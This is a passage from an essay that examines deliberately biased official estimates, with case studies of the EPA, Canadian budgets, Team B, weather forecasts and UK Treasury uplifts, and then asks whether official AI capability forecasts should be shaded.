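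Finkel accepted the criticism about priorities. If one published risk estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another has a 1 in 10 chance, a regulator who compares them may spend money on the wrong risk. He added that a policy of using only the most alarming animal test discourages companies from paying for more tests, since another test could raise the official estimate but never lower it.

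The two sides disagreed more about blame than about remedies. Finkel wanted the EPA to publish the full range of possible risks with their probabilities, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted ranges and probabilities, but wanted officials to act on the expected value. Finkel was wary of averaging theories that contradict each other, because choosing the weights involves judgements that are hidden in the average. For skewed risks, though, the expected value already reflects the worst possibilities, so a regulator could use it and still be fairly cautious.

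The lawyer Howard Latin argued in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988) that it was a mistake to try to keep policy out of the estimates. He thought the science was often too weak to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of a million, so social consequences had to help decide. But he also complained that agencies made some cautious assumptions and used mid-range values for others, without explaining why. So even someone who favours deliberate caution can object when nobody has planned it or worked out its combined effect.

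### Canada's surprise surpluses

Canada's finance department began to lean towards pessimism because its forecasts had been too optimistic. By the early 1990s the federal debt was growing fast, and investors had started to put less trust in the government's plans. According to *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?* (Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues, 2005), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), from 1994 to 1998 the department took the average of private economists' forecasts and deliberately assumed slower growth and higher interest rates than that average. It also set aside a reserve, which went towards paying off debt if it wasn't needed. By 2004 the declared allowances were C$1 billion for "prudence" and C$3 billion for contingencies.

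The government had also promised never to run a deficit. It recorded its first surplus in 1997–98, and surpluses larger than forecast then became routine. *Accountability and Federalism in the Era of Federal Surpluses* reports that eight of them totaled C$62.9 billion, an average of just under C$8 billion a year. If the forecasts had been accurate, the average surplus would have been about C$3 billion, the size of the contingency reserve.

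In 2004 the finance minister asked Tim O'Neill, a former chief economist at the Bank of Montreal, to find out why. O'Neill presented his findings to MPs in June 2005. The Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2005) records how often each part of the budget had been wrong over ten years.

| Part of the budget | Direction of the error | Years out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Forecast too low | 7 |
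| Spending | Forecast too high | 9 |
| Cost of servicing the debt | Forecast too high | 8 |
| Overall balance | Forecast too low | 10 |

If each year's forecast had been as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of ten errors in the same direction would have been about 1 in 500. Some of these errors had an innocent cause, which was that the economy grew faster than private forecasters expected. The IMF economists thought this explained a considerable part of the errors. But O'Neill found that errors in economic forecasts and later revisions to the data explained a significant part of the error in only about four of the years. He blamed the promise never to run a deficit, which he thought had made officials cautious about every line of the budget. He admitted that he had inferred this from the pattern and had no direct evidence.

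A simple calculation shows why such a promise requires so much caution. Suppose the actual balance typically differs from an honest forecast by about C$5 billion (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). With a cushion of C$4 billion, the government would run a deficit about one year in five and have a 91% chance of at least one deficit in ten years. To bring the yearly chance down to one in 20, the department would need about C$8 billion. If it declares only C$4 billion, officials who want to keep the promise have a reason to hide the rest in their forecasts of revenue and spending.

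The comparison with other countries fits this explanation. Of the 11 countries that Mühleisen and colleagues studied, Canada had underestimated its budget balance by the most on average since 1995, even after adjusting for the declared reserves. The errors were mostly small, but nearly all were in the same direction. Economic growth was about half a percentage point higher than forecast, and the openly pessimistic assumptions explained only about 0.1 points of that.

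The cautious forecasts may well have helped the government to control spending, because ministers can't easily demand money that the forecasts don't show. Federal debt fell from 68.4% of GDP in 1995–96 to 38.3% in 2004–05. Spending cuts and strong growth also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the forecasts. The IMF called the caution a rational response to a system in which missing the target would hurt the government but beating it would not.

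MPs were angry anyway. Judy Wasylycia-Leis of the New Democratic Party objected that Parliament learned the size of each surplus only when it was too late to use the money for anything except paying off debt. Monte Solberg, a Conservative, said that the no-deficit rule had become a "lowball-the-surplus rule". The committee had already hired four outside forecasters because it didn't trust the department's figures, but their forecasts for the current year were as much as C$4 billion apart. The department had lost its authority as a forecaster because of the bias, and Parliament had no agreed figure to use instead.

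In Department of Finance Canada's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government's Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005), O'Neill mainly recommended changing the rule to aim for a surplus on average over the economic cycle, so that a deficit in a bad year wouldn't count as a failure. He also wanted the budget to discuss the main risks to its forecasts and to print the department's forecasting record over the past ten years. He opposed an independent forecasting agency because he thought it would make the government less accountable for its own numbers, but Parliament later created an independent budget officer.

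The government that took office in 2006 repeated the criticisms in its first budget. In *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006), the finance department listed the complaint that it had built in more prudence than its public guidelines stated. It also acknowledged that unplanned surpluses had led to large, last-minute spending at the end of the year. So a bias meant to restrain spending had also led to some spending that Parliament had little chance to debate. The new finance minister, Jim Flaherty, promised to stop "the old game" of pretending that there would be no large surplus, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

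Joyce (2009), in *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*, notes that the hidden cushion in Canada's 2008 budget was far too small to prevent a return to deficit after the financial crisis. A cushion big enough to cover such a crisis would have looked absurdly large in an ordinary year.

### Soviet missiles and Team B

American defence planners in the 1960s kept their caution separate from their estimates. The CIA and other agencies wrote joint National Intelligence Estimates, which gave a range for the Soviet Union's future forces. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had his staff test American plans against that range and against a "greater-than-expected threat" that went beyond it. The greater threat was a planning case, so analysts could make it more demanding without changing their estimates of what was likely.

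Planning for the worst still had drawbacks. In a 1967 speech, McNamara recalled that in 1961 he had no evidence that the Soviet Union intended to build as many missiles as it could, but he expanded America's forces in case it did. With better information, he said, the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. He also argued that each side's build-up provoked the other, a problem that a regulator of chemicals doesn't face. A government can tell readers of its planning case that the threat is unlikely, but a rival government sees only the missiles.

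The intelligence estimates then proved too low. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had deployed more long-range missiles than forecast. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a detailed account of the errors. Critics concluded that the CIA had a lasting bias. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let groups of outside experts, known as Team B, write competing assessments using the agency's secret information.

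This might have been a useful way to correct bias, but the panel on Soviet intentions consisted mainly of people already known for thinking the CIA complacent. The panel, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it suggested that one might exist undetected, reasoning that would prevent any lack of evidence from lowering the estimate.

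Pipes defended the exercise by arguing that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. He may have been right about that and still have produced poor weapons forecasts. Team B also set out to correct the CIA's underestimates after the agency had already begun to overestimate. A later CIA review found that from 1974 to 1986 the agency had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces.

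Team B's conclusions soon leaked to newspapers. Readers learned that outside experts thought the threat was greater, but they couldn't see the secret evidence or judge which team had used it better. Publishing two estimates helps readers only if they can compare the forecasters.

### Punishing misses, then false alarms

Political punishment can bias an agency's estimates without any order from above. In a 2011 article, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers describe what they call "accountability ping-pong" in American intelligence. Critics faulted the agencies for failing to connect the clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies then concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. When nobody found the stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, critics faulted the agencies for connecting too much.

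An earlier miss also contributed to the Iraq error. Analysts had failed to detect much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that, before the 2003 invasion, analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. That standard reduced the risk of another miss but increased the risk of a false alarm.

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 worrying reports, ten of which describe real plots. With a strict standard of evidence, it catches six plots and raises 40 false alarms. After a miss, politicians demand more warnings, so the agency loosens the standard, catches nine plots and raises 250 false alarms. After an embarrassing false alarm, politicians demand caution, and the agency returns to the strict standard. Its analysts have become no better at telling real plots from harmless reports.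 If they could catch nine plots with only 40 false alarms, the agency would satisfy both demands.

When critics punish an agency for a miss or a false alarm, they in effect decide how heavily it weighs one against the other. Because they are reacting to the latest scandal, that weighting may change sharply even when the harm from each error hasn't. Tetlock and Mellers recommend scoring analysts' forecasts and testing which methods improve them. Scores over many forecasts can show whether an agency has become more accurate or is only raising alarms more readily.

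### The Weather Channel's chance of rain

The Weather Channel is a private American broadcaster, not an official body, but researchers have measured the bias in its forecasts unusually well. In a 2008 study, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim checked 14 months of its forecasts for 42 places. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Its near-term forecasts were much more accurate when they gave probabilities in the middle of the range.

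The company's motive was commercial. One of its vice-presidents told the writer Nate Silver that unbiased rain forecasts would probably get it into trouble. People who cancel a picnic over a 20% chance of rain seldom complain if it stays dry, but people who get soaked after a forecast of 5% blame the forecaster.

The bias leads people who use the cost-loss rule to take precautions that aren't worth the cost. Suppose a builder covers wet concrete whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the channel forecasts 20% when the true chance is 5%, the builder will pay for covers that on average cost more than they save. The builder's threshold already accounts for the damage rain would do, so the channel counts that damage a second time when it inflates the forecast.

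A builder who has read the study can correct for the channel's bias by treating a 20% chance of rain as 5%. This works only because rain forecasts, like tornado warnings, are frequent enough for outsiders to measure the bias, and only while the bias stays the same. If an agency makes one important forecast every two years, its readers have too few forecasts to measure its bias.

### The UK Treasury's uplifts

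Since 2003 the UK Treasury has told officials to raise their estimates of what public projects will cost. The purpose is accuracy, although from the outside it looks like shading because the published figure is higher than the project team's own. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald had studied 50 large public projects and found that their costs usually exceeded the early estimates. The Treasury's guidance turned those overruns into percentages for officials to add to their estimates.

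| Type of project | Highest recommended uplift to capital cost |
|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% |

Officials start from the highest uplift and reduce it as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. A road with a finished design and a signed contract therefore gets a smaller uplift than an early proposal. The uplift is explicit, so a reader can subtract it to recover the original estimate.

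Guidance written for the Department for Transport in 2004 shows how an agency can add caution separately from correcting a bias. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI compared new projects with the record of similar completed ones. A rail project's estimate had to be raised by 40% to give it an even chance of staying within budget, and by 57% to reduce the chance of an overrun to one in five. For a railway first estimated at £1 billion, the larger increase adds £570 million. Of this, £400 million corrects a measured error, and £170 million is a margin for a government that considers overruns worse than underspending. A minister can argue about that margin separately.

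The uplifts can fail if project teams that expect the Treasury to add 40% make their first estimates even lower, or if contractors treat the extra money as theirs to spend. They also depend on new projects resembling past ones, so officials have to keep measuring overruns and updating the percentages.

### How the cases compare

Some of these biases were easier to tolerate than others, depending partly on whether officials disclosed the adjustment, applied it only once, and made a best estimate available alongside it.

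| Case | Disclosed? | Applied once? | Best estimate available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA cancer risks | The direction was public, but few people knew the size | No, at many stages | Rarely |
| Canadian budgets | The reserves were, but the extra caution wasn't | No, in revenue, spending and the reserves | For the economy, but not for the budget balance |
| Greater-than-expected threat | Yes, to the planners who used it | Kept in a separate planning case | Yes, inside the government |
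| Weather Channel | No, until outsiders measured it | Unknown | Not from the channel |
| UK Treasury uplifts | Yes, as published percentages | Meant to be | Yes, with the original estimate |

Team B doesn't fit the table, because its members believed their figures. The intelligence agencies of 2002 don't fit either, because they never announced an adjustment and may not have realised they were making one.

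Disclosure was not enough by itself. Everyone at the EPA could read that its figures were upper bounds, and Canada announced its reserves in every budget. But in both cases officials had also built caution into other parts of their estimates, so readers who corrected only for the disclosed part still got the wrong answer. If officials apply the adjustment only once, readers can reverse it. Publishing a best estimate alongside the adjusted one spares readers that step and lets outsiders score the estimate against what happens.

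Five cases are too few to prove that these features made the difference. The Treasury also had the easiest job, because it could measure past overruns in pounds, while the EPA could seldom find out how many cancers a chemical had caused. Canada's budgets are a fairer test, since the department learned the true balance every year. It could have printed its best estimate with the cushion on a separate line, but MPs would then have known how much money there was to spend.

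## Should official estimates of AI capability be biased on purpose?

An agency that publishes one figure for many readers shouldn't bias it on purpose. Bias can reduce the average harm from errors for a reader who uses one number to make one decision and knows how the harm from underestimating compares with the harm from overestimating. But official AI estimates usually have many readers who want different things. The best argument for deliberate bias is that scientists can't avoid judging which errors matter most, so an agency that claims to publish a neutral figure may have made that judgment without noticing.

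### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk forces scientists to make ethical judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison takes much better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

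An AI agency has to decide how much evidence it needs before announcing that no current system can break into a bank without human help. If the announcement is wrong, banks will go unprotected, so the agency can reasonably ask for stronger evidence than it would need to announce the opposite.

But Rudner's argument is about when to accept a claim. An agency can require strong evidence before it reassures banks and still publish its best estimate of growth. Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments in their work, which is a reason against an agency biasing its figures without telling readers.

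Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers must decide how large an increase in cancer among the exposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. To reduce both, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

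AI testers face the same trade-off. Suppose that, on average, harmless models solve 30% of an agency's hacking tasks and dangerous ones solve 60%, and that the agency issues a warning if a model reaches a set score.

| Number of tasks | Pass mark | Chance of a false alarm from a harmless model | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 20 | 8 | 23% | 2% |
| 40 | 18 | 3% | 2% |

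With only 20 tasks, the testers can't choose between pass marks of ten and eight without deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. A minister who hears only "warning" or "no warning" can't reverse that decision. Douglas therefore thinks scientists can't leave every value judgment to the people who use their results, especially because the public treats what scientists say as authoritative.

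Douglas also limits the role of values. Scientists may ask for more evidence because a mistake would be serious, but they can't treat the seriousness of a mistake as evidence that a claim is true. A tester who fears cyberattacks could therefore lower the pass mark from ten to eight and say so. A forecaster who expects 5 doublings but reports 6.3 as the most likely outcome is much harder to defend, because that is a false statement about the evidence. Douglas's argument supports cautious testing standards better than it supports deliberately biased forecasts.

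### Readers who use one number

The practical case for shading is that a ministry may copy one figure from an official document into its plans and ignore everything else. If so, the agency has to choose that figure. If an underestimate harms the ministry four times as much as an overestimate of the same size, publishing the median would leave it worse off on average than publishing the 80th percentile.

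Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers must, in practice, make value judgments because of the form in which they have to report. For example, a government risk register might call any probability below 10% "low" and anything above it "medium". An adviser who thinks the chance of an AI-assisted attack is between 8% and 15% has to choose one label, and can't do that sensibly without considering what officials do with risks in each category.

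Latin points out that a scientist can properly suspend judgment until better data arrive, but a regulator who does so has in effect decided in favour of whoever benefits from the current rules. Demanding scientific proof can therefore favour inaction. He suggests that agencies choosing between competing risk estimates consider whether a wrong estimate could lead to catastrophe and whether the uncertainty is likely to be resolved soon. But he wants public discussion of such criteria first, so his argument doesn't support a margin that readers don't know about.

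Some people might also want to raise estimates because institutions react too slowly. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 5 doublings, but a ministry is ready for only 3 and each year moves its preparations halfway towards the latest forecast. If the agency forecasts 5 doublings, the ministry will be ready for 4 by the end of the year. The agency would have to forecast 7 for the ministry to be ready for 5.

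This works only as long as the ministry keeps its habit. A new minister who takes the forecast at face value will prepare for 7 doublings. Publishing a higher number also can't shorten government delays, such as the 18 months Illinois allowed before its first audits. It might persuade a legislature to start earlier, but the agency could try to do that honestly by publishing its forecast of 5 doublings and reporting that the ministry is on course to be ready for only 4.

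### The case for reporting probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A vet might reasonably use it on a pet monkey when a doctor wouldn't use it on a child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe is bound to fail one of them. Applying the strictest reader's standard doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less to lose.

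Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which also requires a judgment about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it would be hard to apply even with one. He conceded too that it looked nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability.

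Rudner's objection is a problem for AI forecasts, because an agency has no neutral way to decide how much weight to give a fast-growth view. But the agency can publish results for several weights instead of a single figure, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on that choice.

*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) describes the philosopher Gregor Betz's view that scientists can avoid value judgments by weakening their claims until almost no doubt remains. They can give a range, report the results of several models or state what follows from an assumption. Betz wants claims as certain as "coal burns", so that nobody has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Scientists would then provide the facts and leave the value judgments to elected politicians.

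METR's doubling times can easily be put as if-then statements. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, they will grow about 300-fold in two years. This is simple arithmetic, and it holds whether underestimating or overestimating growth is the worse error. But a minister still has to decide which doubling time to plan for, and may reasonably ask the agency which is most likely.

Ward and Creel think few useful claims can be as certain as Betz wants. A climate scientist might have to say that average temperatures will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. AI forecasts have the same problem. The agency from the earlier examples expects 5 doublings in two years, with a standard deviation of 1.5. To be 99.9% sure of being right, it would have to predict between 0.1 and 9.9 doublings, which means anything from almost no growth to nearly 1,000-fold growth. Other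 critics whom Ward and Creel cite argue that deciding which doubts are "reasonable" is itself a value judgment, and that heavily hedged advice may be too complex for non-experts to follow.

But Ward and Creel still favour hedging in many cases, for a political reason. They argue that when a government forces people to do something, it owes them reasons they can judge by shared standards. A shaded forecast fails this test when readers can't separate the evidence from the margin. If the government makes an AI company buy a licence because of a forecast of 6.3 doublings, the company can fairly object that 1.3 of them came from somebody's opinion about how bad each kind of error would be.

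Latin reports that under President Carter, American agencies usually treated a risk above one death per million exposed people as unacceptable if they could feasibly control it. Under President Reagan, they tolerated risks as high as one in 10,000, and in some settings one in 100. Voters are entitled to change how much risk their government accepts. But if agencies built that choice into their estimates, the official danger of a chemical would fall after an election even though the chemical was just as poisonous.

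The two sides are closer than they appear, because even Stamenkovic (2023), who argues in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, doesn't think they can exclude it. But even if Douglas is right that some value judgments are unavoidable, that doesn't justify adding an avoidable one by shading the final estimate. A supporter of shading might answer that strict standards of proof have already pushed official estimates down, so a margin only offsets this. If past forecasts show that they have, the agency should raise its best estimate, but it would then be correcting a bias rather than adding one. If past forecasts don't show this, the agency is guessing at both the size and the direction of the error.

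### One figure for three readers

Departments in any government, like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, can have different stakes in the same estimate. Suppose three departments use the same AI forecast. A security ministry would lose 90 million for each doubling by which the forecast is too low, and 10 million for each doubling by which it is too high. A research council would lose 10 million per doubling either way. An education ministry uses the forecast to decide how many radiologists to train. If the forecast is too high, it will train too few, so it would lose 30 million per doubling for an overestimate and only 10 million for an underestimate.

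Their cost ratios are 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3. Under the quantile rule they should plan for 6.9, 5.0 and 4.0 doublings, or roughly 120-fold, 32-fold and 16-fold growth. The table shows what each department would lose on average, in millions, if it planned for the figure at the top of the column.

| Department | 6.9 doublings | 5.0 doublings | 4.0 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security ministry | 26 | 60 | 113 |
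| Research council | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Education ministry | 60 | 24 | 19 |

An official estimate raised from 5.0 to 6.9 to suit the security ministry would cost the education ministry about three times as much as its own best figure would. But leaving the estimate at 5.0 would cost the security ministry more than twice as much as 6.9 would.

If all three departments insisted on using the same number, the best choice would be about 5.7 doublings. They would lose a total of 85 million, compared with 96 million at 5.0. So biasing the estimate slightly can help when readers will use only one figure. But if each department used its own figure, they would lose only 57 million. The agency would also have to know all three departments' costs to find the best shared number, and it could then give each department the right number instead.

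### Three offices, three margins

Government forecasts usually pass through several offices. Suppose an agency's testing team estimates 5 doublings but reports the 80th percentile, 6.3, to be safe. The agency's forecasters mistake 6.3 for a best estimate, assume the same standard deviation, and raise the figure to what they think is the 80th percentile, 7.5. The ministry does the same and plans for 8.8.

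Each office has treated an underestimate as four times as bad as an overestimate. Together they have moved the estimate to the 99.4th percentile of the original distribution, which would make sense only if an underestimate were about 170 times as bad. The planned time horizon is almost 14 times as long as the one the testers expected.

At the true cost ratio, with losses of 40 million and 10 million per doubling, the ministry would lose 21 million on average with one margin and 27 million with two. With all three it would lose 38 million, more than the 30 million it would lose with none. The Environmental Protection Agency's cancer estimates had the same fault, with more stages. This can happen even if no office in the chain is careless, as long as each passes on a single figure without recording the margin it added.

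### What happens when readers expect shading

Readers who know about a margin can subtract it. If a ministry knows that an agency adds 1.3 doublings to its estimates, it will read 6.3 doublings and plan for 5, just as it would have if the agency had published 5. An agency that wants the ministry to plan for 6.3 might then publish 7.6, but this would work only until the ministry learned to subtract 2.6.

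*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens when an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard version, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the receiver's loss is (θ − a)² and the sender's is (θ + b − a)². In the AI case, θ is the number of doublings that will happen, a is the number the ministry prepares for, and b is the extra margin the agency wants. The agency knows θ, but the ministry doesn't and can't check what the agency tells it.

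If b isn't zero, the agency can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would always want to report a higher one. It can only tell the ministry which of a few ranges the figure is in. The table gives the most informative message the ministry can believe if growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8 doublings.

| Extra margin the agency wants, in doublings | Most the ministry can learn |
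|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure |
| 0.5 | Whether growth will be between 2 and 4 doublings or between 4 and 8 |
| 1 | Whether growth will be between 2 and 3 doublings or between 3 and 8 |
| 1.5 or more | Nothing |

In the second row, the ministry prepares for 3 doublings if it hears the lower range and 6 if it hears the higher one. If the true figure is 4, the agency would like the ministry to prepare for 4.5, which is halfway between 3 and 6, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 4 the figure is on. As the margin grows, the lower range shrinks until it disappears. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an online tutorial, calls the final state a "babbling equilibrium", in which the message carries no information.

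With the normal distribution from the earlier examples, the agency's message always carries some information, but sometimes very little. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, the agency wants a margin of 1.3 doublings. It can then tell the ministry little more than whether growth will be above or below about 2 doublings, and growth will be above that level about 98% of the time. The ministry will nearly always prepare for about 5.1 doublings, almost exactly what it would have prepared for without an agency.

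Real agencies are in a better position than the sender in this model because they can publish their data and methods. An agency can also commit itself to a fixed margin and publish it, as the UK Treasury does with its uplifts, so that readers can subtract it to recover the original estimate. Margins do damage when an agency sets them at its own discretion. But a published margin is of limited use, since readers who disagree with it will remove it and readers who agree could have added it themselves. It mainly helps readers who trust the agency and don't have time to make the adjustment.

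Shading also makes a forecaster hard to judge. If an agency forecasts 6.3 doublings and only 4 happen, it can say the figure was high on purpose. If 8 happen, it can say its forecast was higher than most. Vague language gives forecasters the same protection. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) describes a panel where the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained about phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. An undisclosed margin is worse in one respect, because readers can tell when a phrase is vague.

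### What official bodies publish now

The best-known official reports on AI give measurements, ranges and scenarios. Bengio and colleagues report time horizons at two success rates, use a doubling time of seven months and present the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 without choosing between them. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months. A reader can't work out the 80th percentile from a range or a set of scenarios without knowing how likely each part is. A ministry that wanted to apply its own cost ratio would have to supply those probabilities itself.

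The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly test existing models, so they publish far more about present abilities than about future growth. Budget offices are more used to publishing the uncertainty in their forecasts. The US Congressional Budget Office aims its forecasts at the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes fan charts that show how probable outcomes other than its central forecast are. But both offices forecast the economy and the public finances, not AI capability.

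Both international panels discuss the evidence dilemma, but neither says how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, and their members would have trouble agreeing on a number. The 29 countries that nominated advisers to the international report have different hospitals, armies and budgets, so a margin that suited one could easily mislead another. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its contents, so no government could set that number for them.

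Even without deliberate shading, the choice of measurement to emphasise can change an estimate considerably. For the best systems of 2025, the time horizon at 50% success is more than two doublings above the one at 80%. That difference is larger than the shading that a 9-to-1 cost ratio would justify in the earlier example.

Which success rate matters depends on the reader, so neither is neutral. A criminal who can make five independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so a security ministry should pay attention to the longer horizon, the one measured at 50%. A hospital that needs its software to work every time will find even 80% much too low. Douglas's argument applies here, because a report that printed only one of these figures would favour one kind of reader before anybody had made a forecast. Printing both avoids this problem and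 takes almost no extra work.

### Alternatives to shading

Publishing the full probability distribution would solve the three departments' problem, since each could use the percentile that fits its own risks from an estimate that is too high or too low. It wouldn't help a minister who wants one number and may pick the middle or most alarming one without considering those risks. It also wouldn't settle how much weight the fast view deserves. If experts disagree about that, the agency has to publish several distributions, and fewer people will read them.

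An agency can make the distribution easier to use by labelling percentiles with the decisions they suit. In the example, it might recommend 6.9 doublings for sizing network defences, 5.0 for research planning and 4.0 for deciding how many doctors to train. Jeffrey allowed for something like this when he said a scientist could make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis. In *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) similarly recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several policy packages for different goals.

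Somebody still has to choose the cost ratio behind each label. If the agency does it, scientists are again making the value judgment, although readers can now see it. It would be better for each department to supply its own ratio in writing, because the department has to defend the decision and knows most about what it would lose. Even then, a lobbyist could quote the doctors' figure in a debate about network defences.

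Officials can prepare for worse outcomes without biasing their best estimate by using a separate planning case. The UK government prepares for many emergencies with a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event that officials consider plausible after leaving out highly unlikely ones. But people can still mistake a planning case for a prediction. In July 2009 the government's planning figure for swine flu was up to 65,000 deaths. Newspapers reported the number widely, often as if it were a prediction, and fewer than 500 people died.

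Officials also have to decide what counts as reasonable. In 2011 a committee of MPs suspected that officials had chosen some worst cases partly according to how much the government was willing to spend on preparations. An agency can reduce this problem by stating how likely its planning case is. In the AI example, it would state that a planning case of 8 doublings has about a 2% chance of being reached or exceeded, so that anyone who thinks this too cautious or too lax can object.

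Planning around one scenario can also narrow people's thinking. In 2024, the UK's official inquiry into Covid-19 criticised the government for having relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. A ministry that prepared only for 8 doublings in AI hacking ability could likewise be unprepared for rapid progress in a different ability.

Preset triggers, such as a law that takes effect only when tests show a specified dangerous ability, still require forecasting because they have to allow for lead time.

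Suppose systems become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 40 hours, and a regulator needs 12 months to get ready once the horizon reaches a trigger level. If the doubling time is six months, the horizon will double twice in those 12 months, so the trigger should be 10 hours. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the regulator will be ready two months early. If it is four months, the horizon will be 80 hours, twice the dangerous level, when the regulator is ready. Legislators who fear being late will want to set the trigger below 10 hours, so they will again have to decide how large a margin to add.

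Triggers also depend on precise measurement. METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covers about two doublings, which is as large as the gap between the trigger and the danger in this example. Companies would have a strong reason to argue that their model was at the low end of the interval. The law would have to specify whether the duties start when the central estimate reaches the trigger or when the top of the interval does, and that choice again depends on which error is worse.

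If an agency publishes its unshaded probabilities and an outside body scores them, readers can find out whether its estimates deserve trust, and the agency can discover biases it didn't know it had. But a ministry can't use the scores to decide how much to spend on protection, because even a perfectly accurate forecaster doesn't know what the ministry would lose. Scores for forecasts that look two years ahead also take years to accumulate.

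The people in charge may also not want to make forecasts that can be scored. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give explicit numbers, because they can at best tie with less prominent forecasters and they risk losing status if they are wrong. The head of a national AI agency faces the same incentives. A government that wants scoreable forecasts will probably have to require the agency by law to publish them by set dates and keep old ones online.
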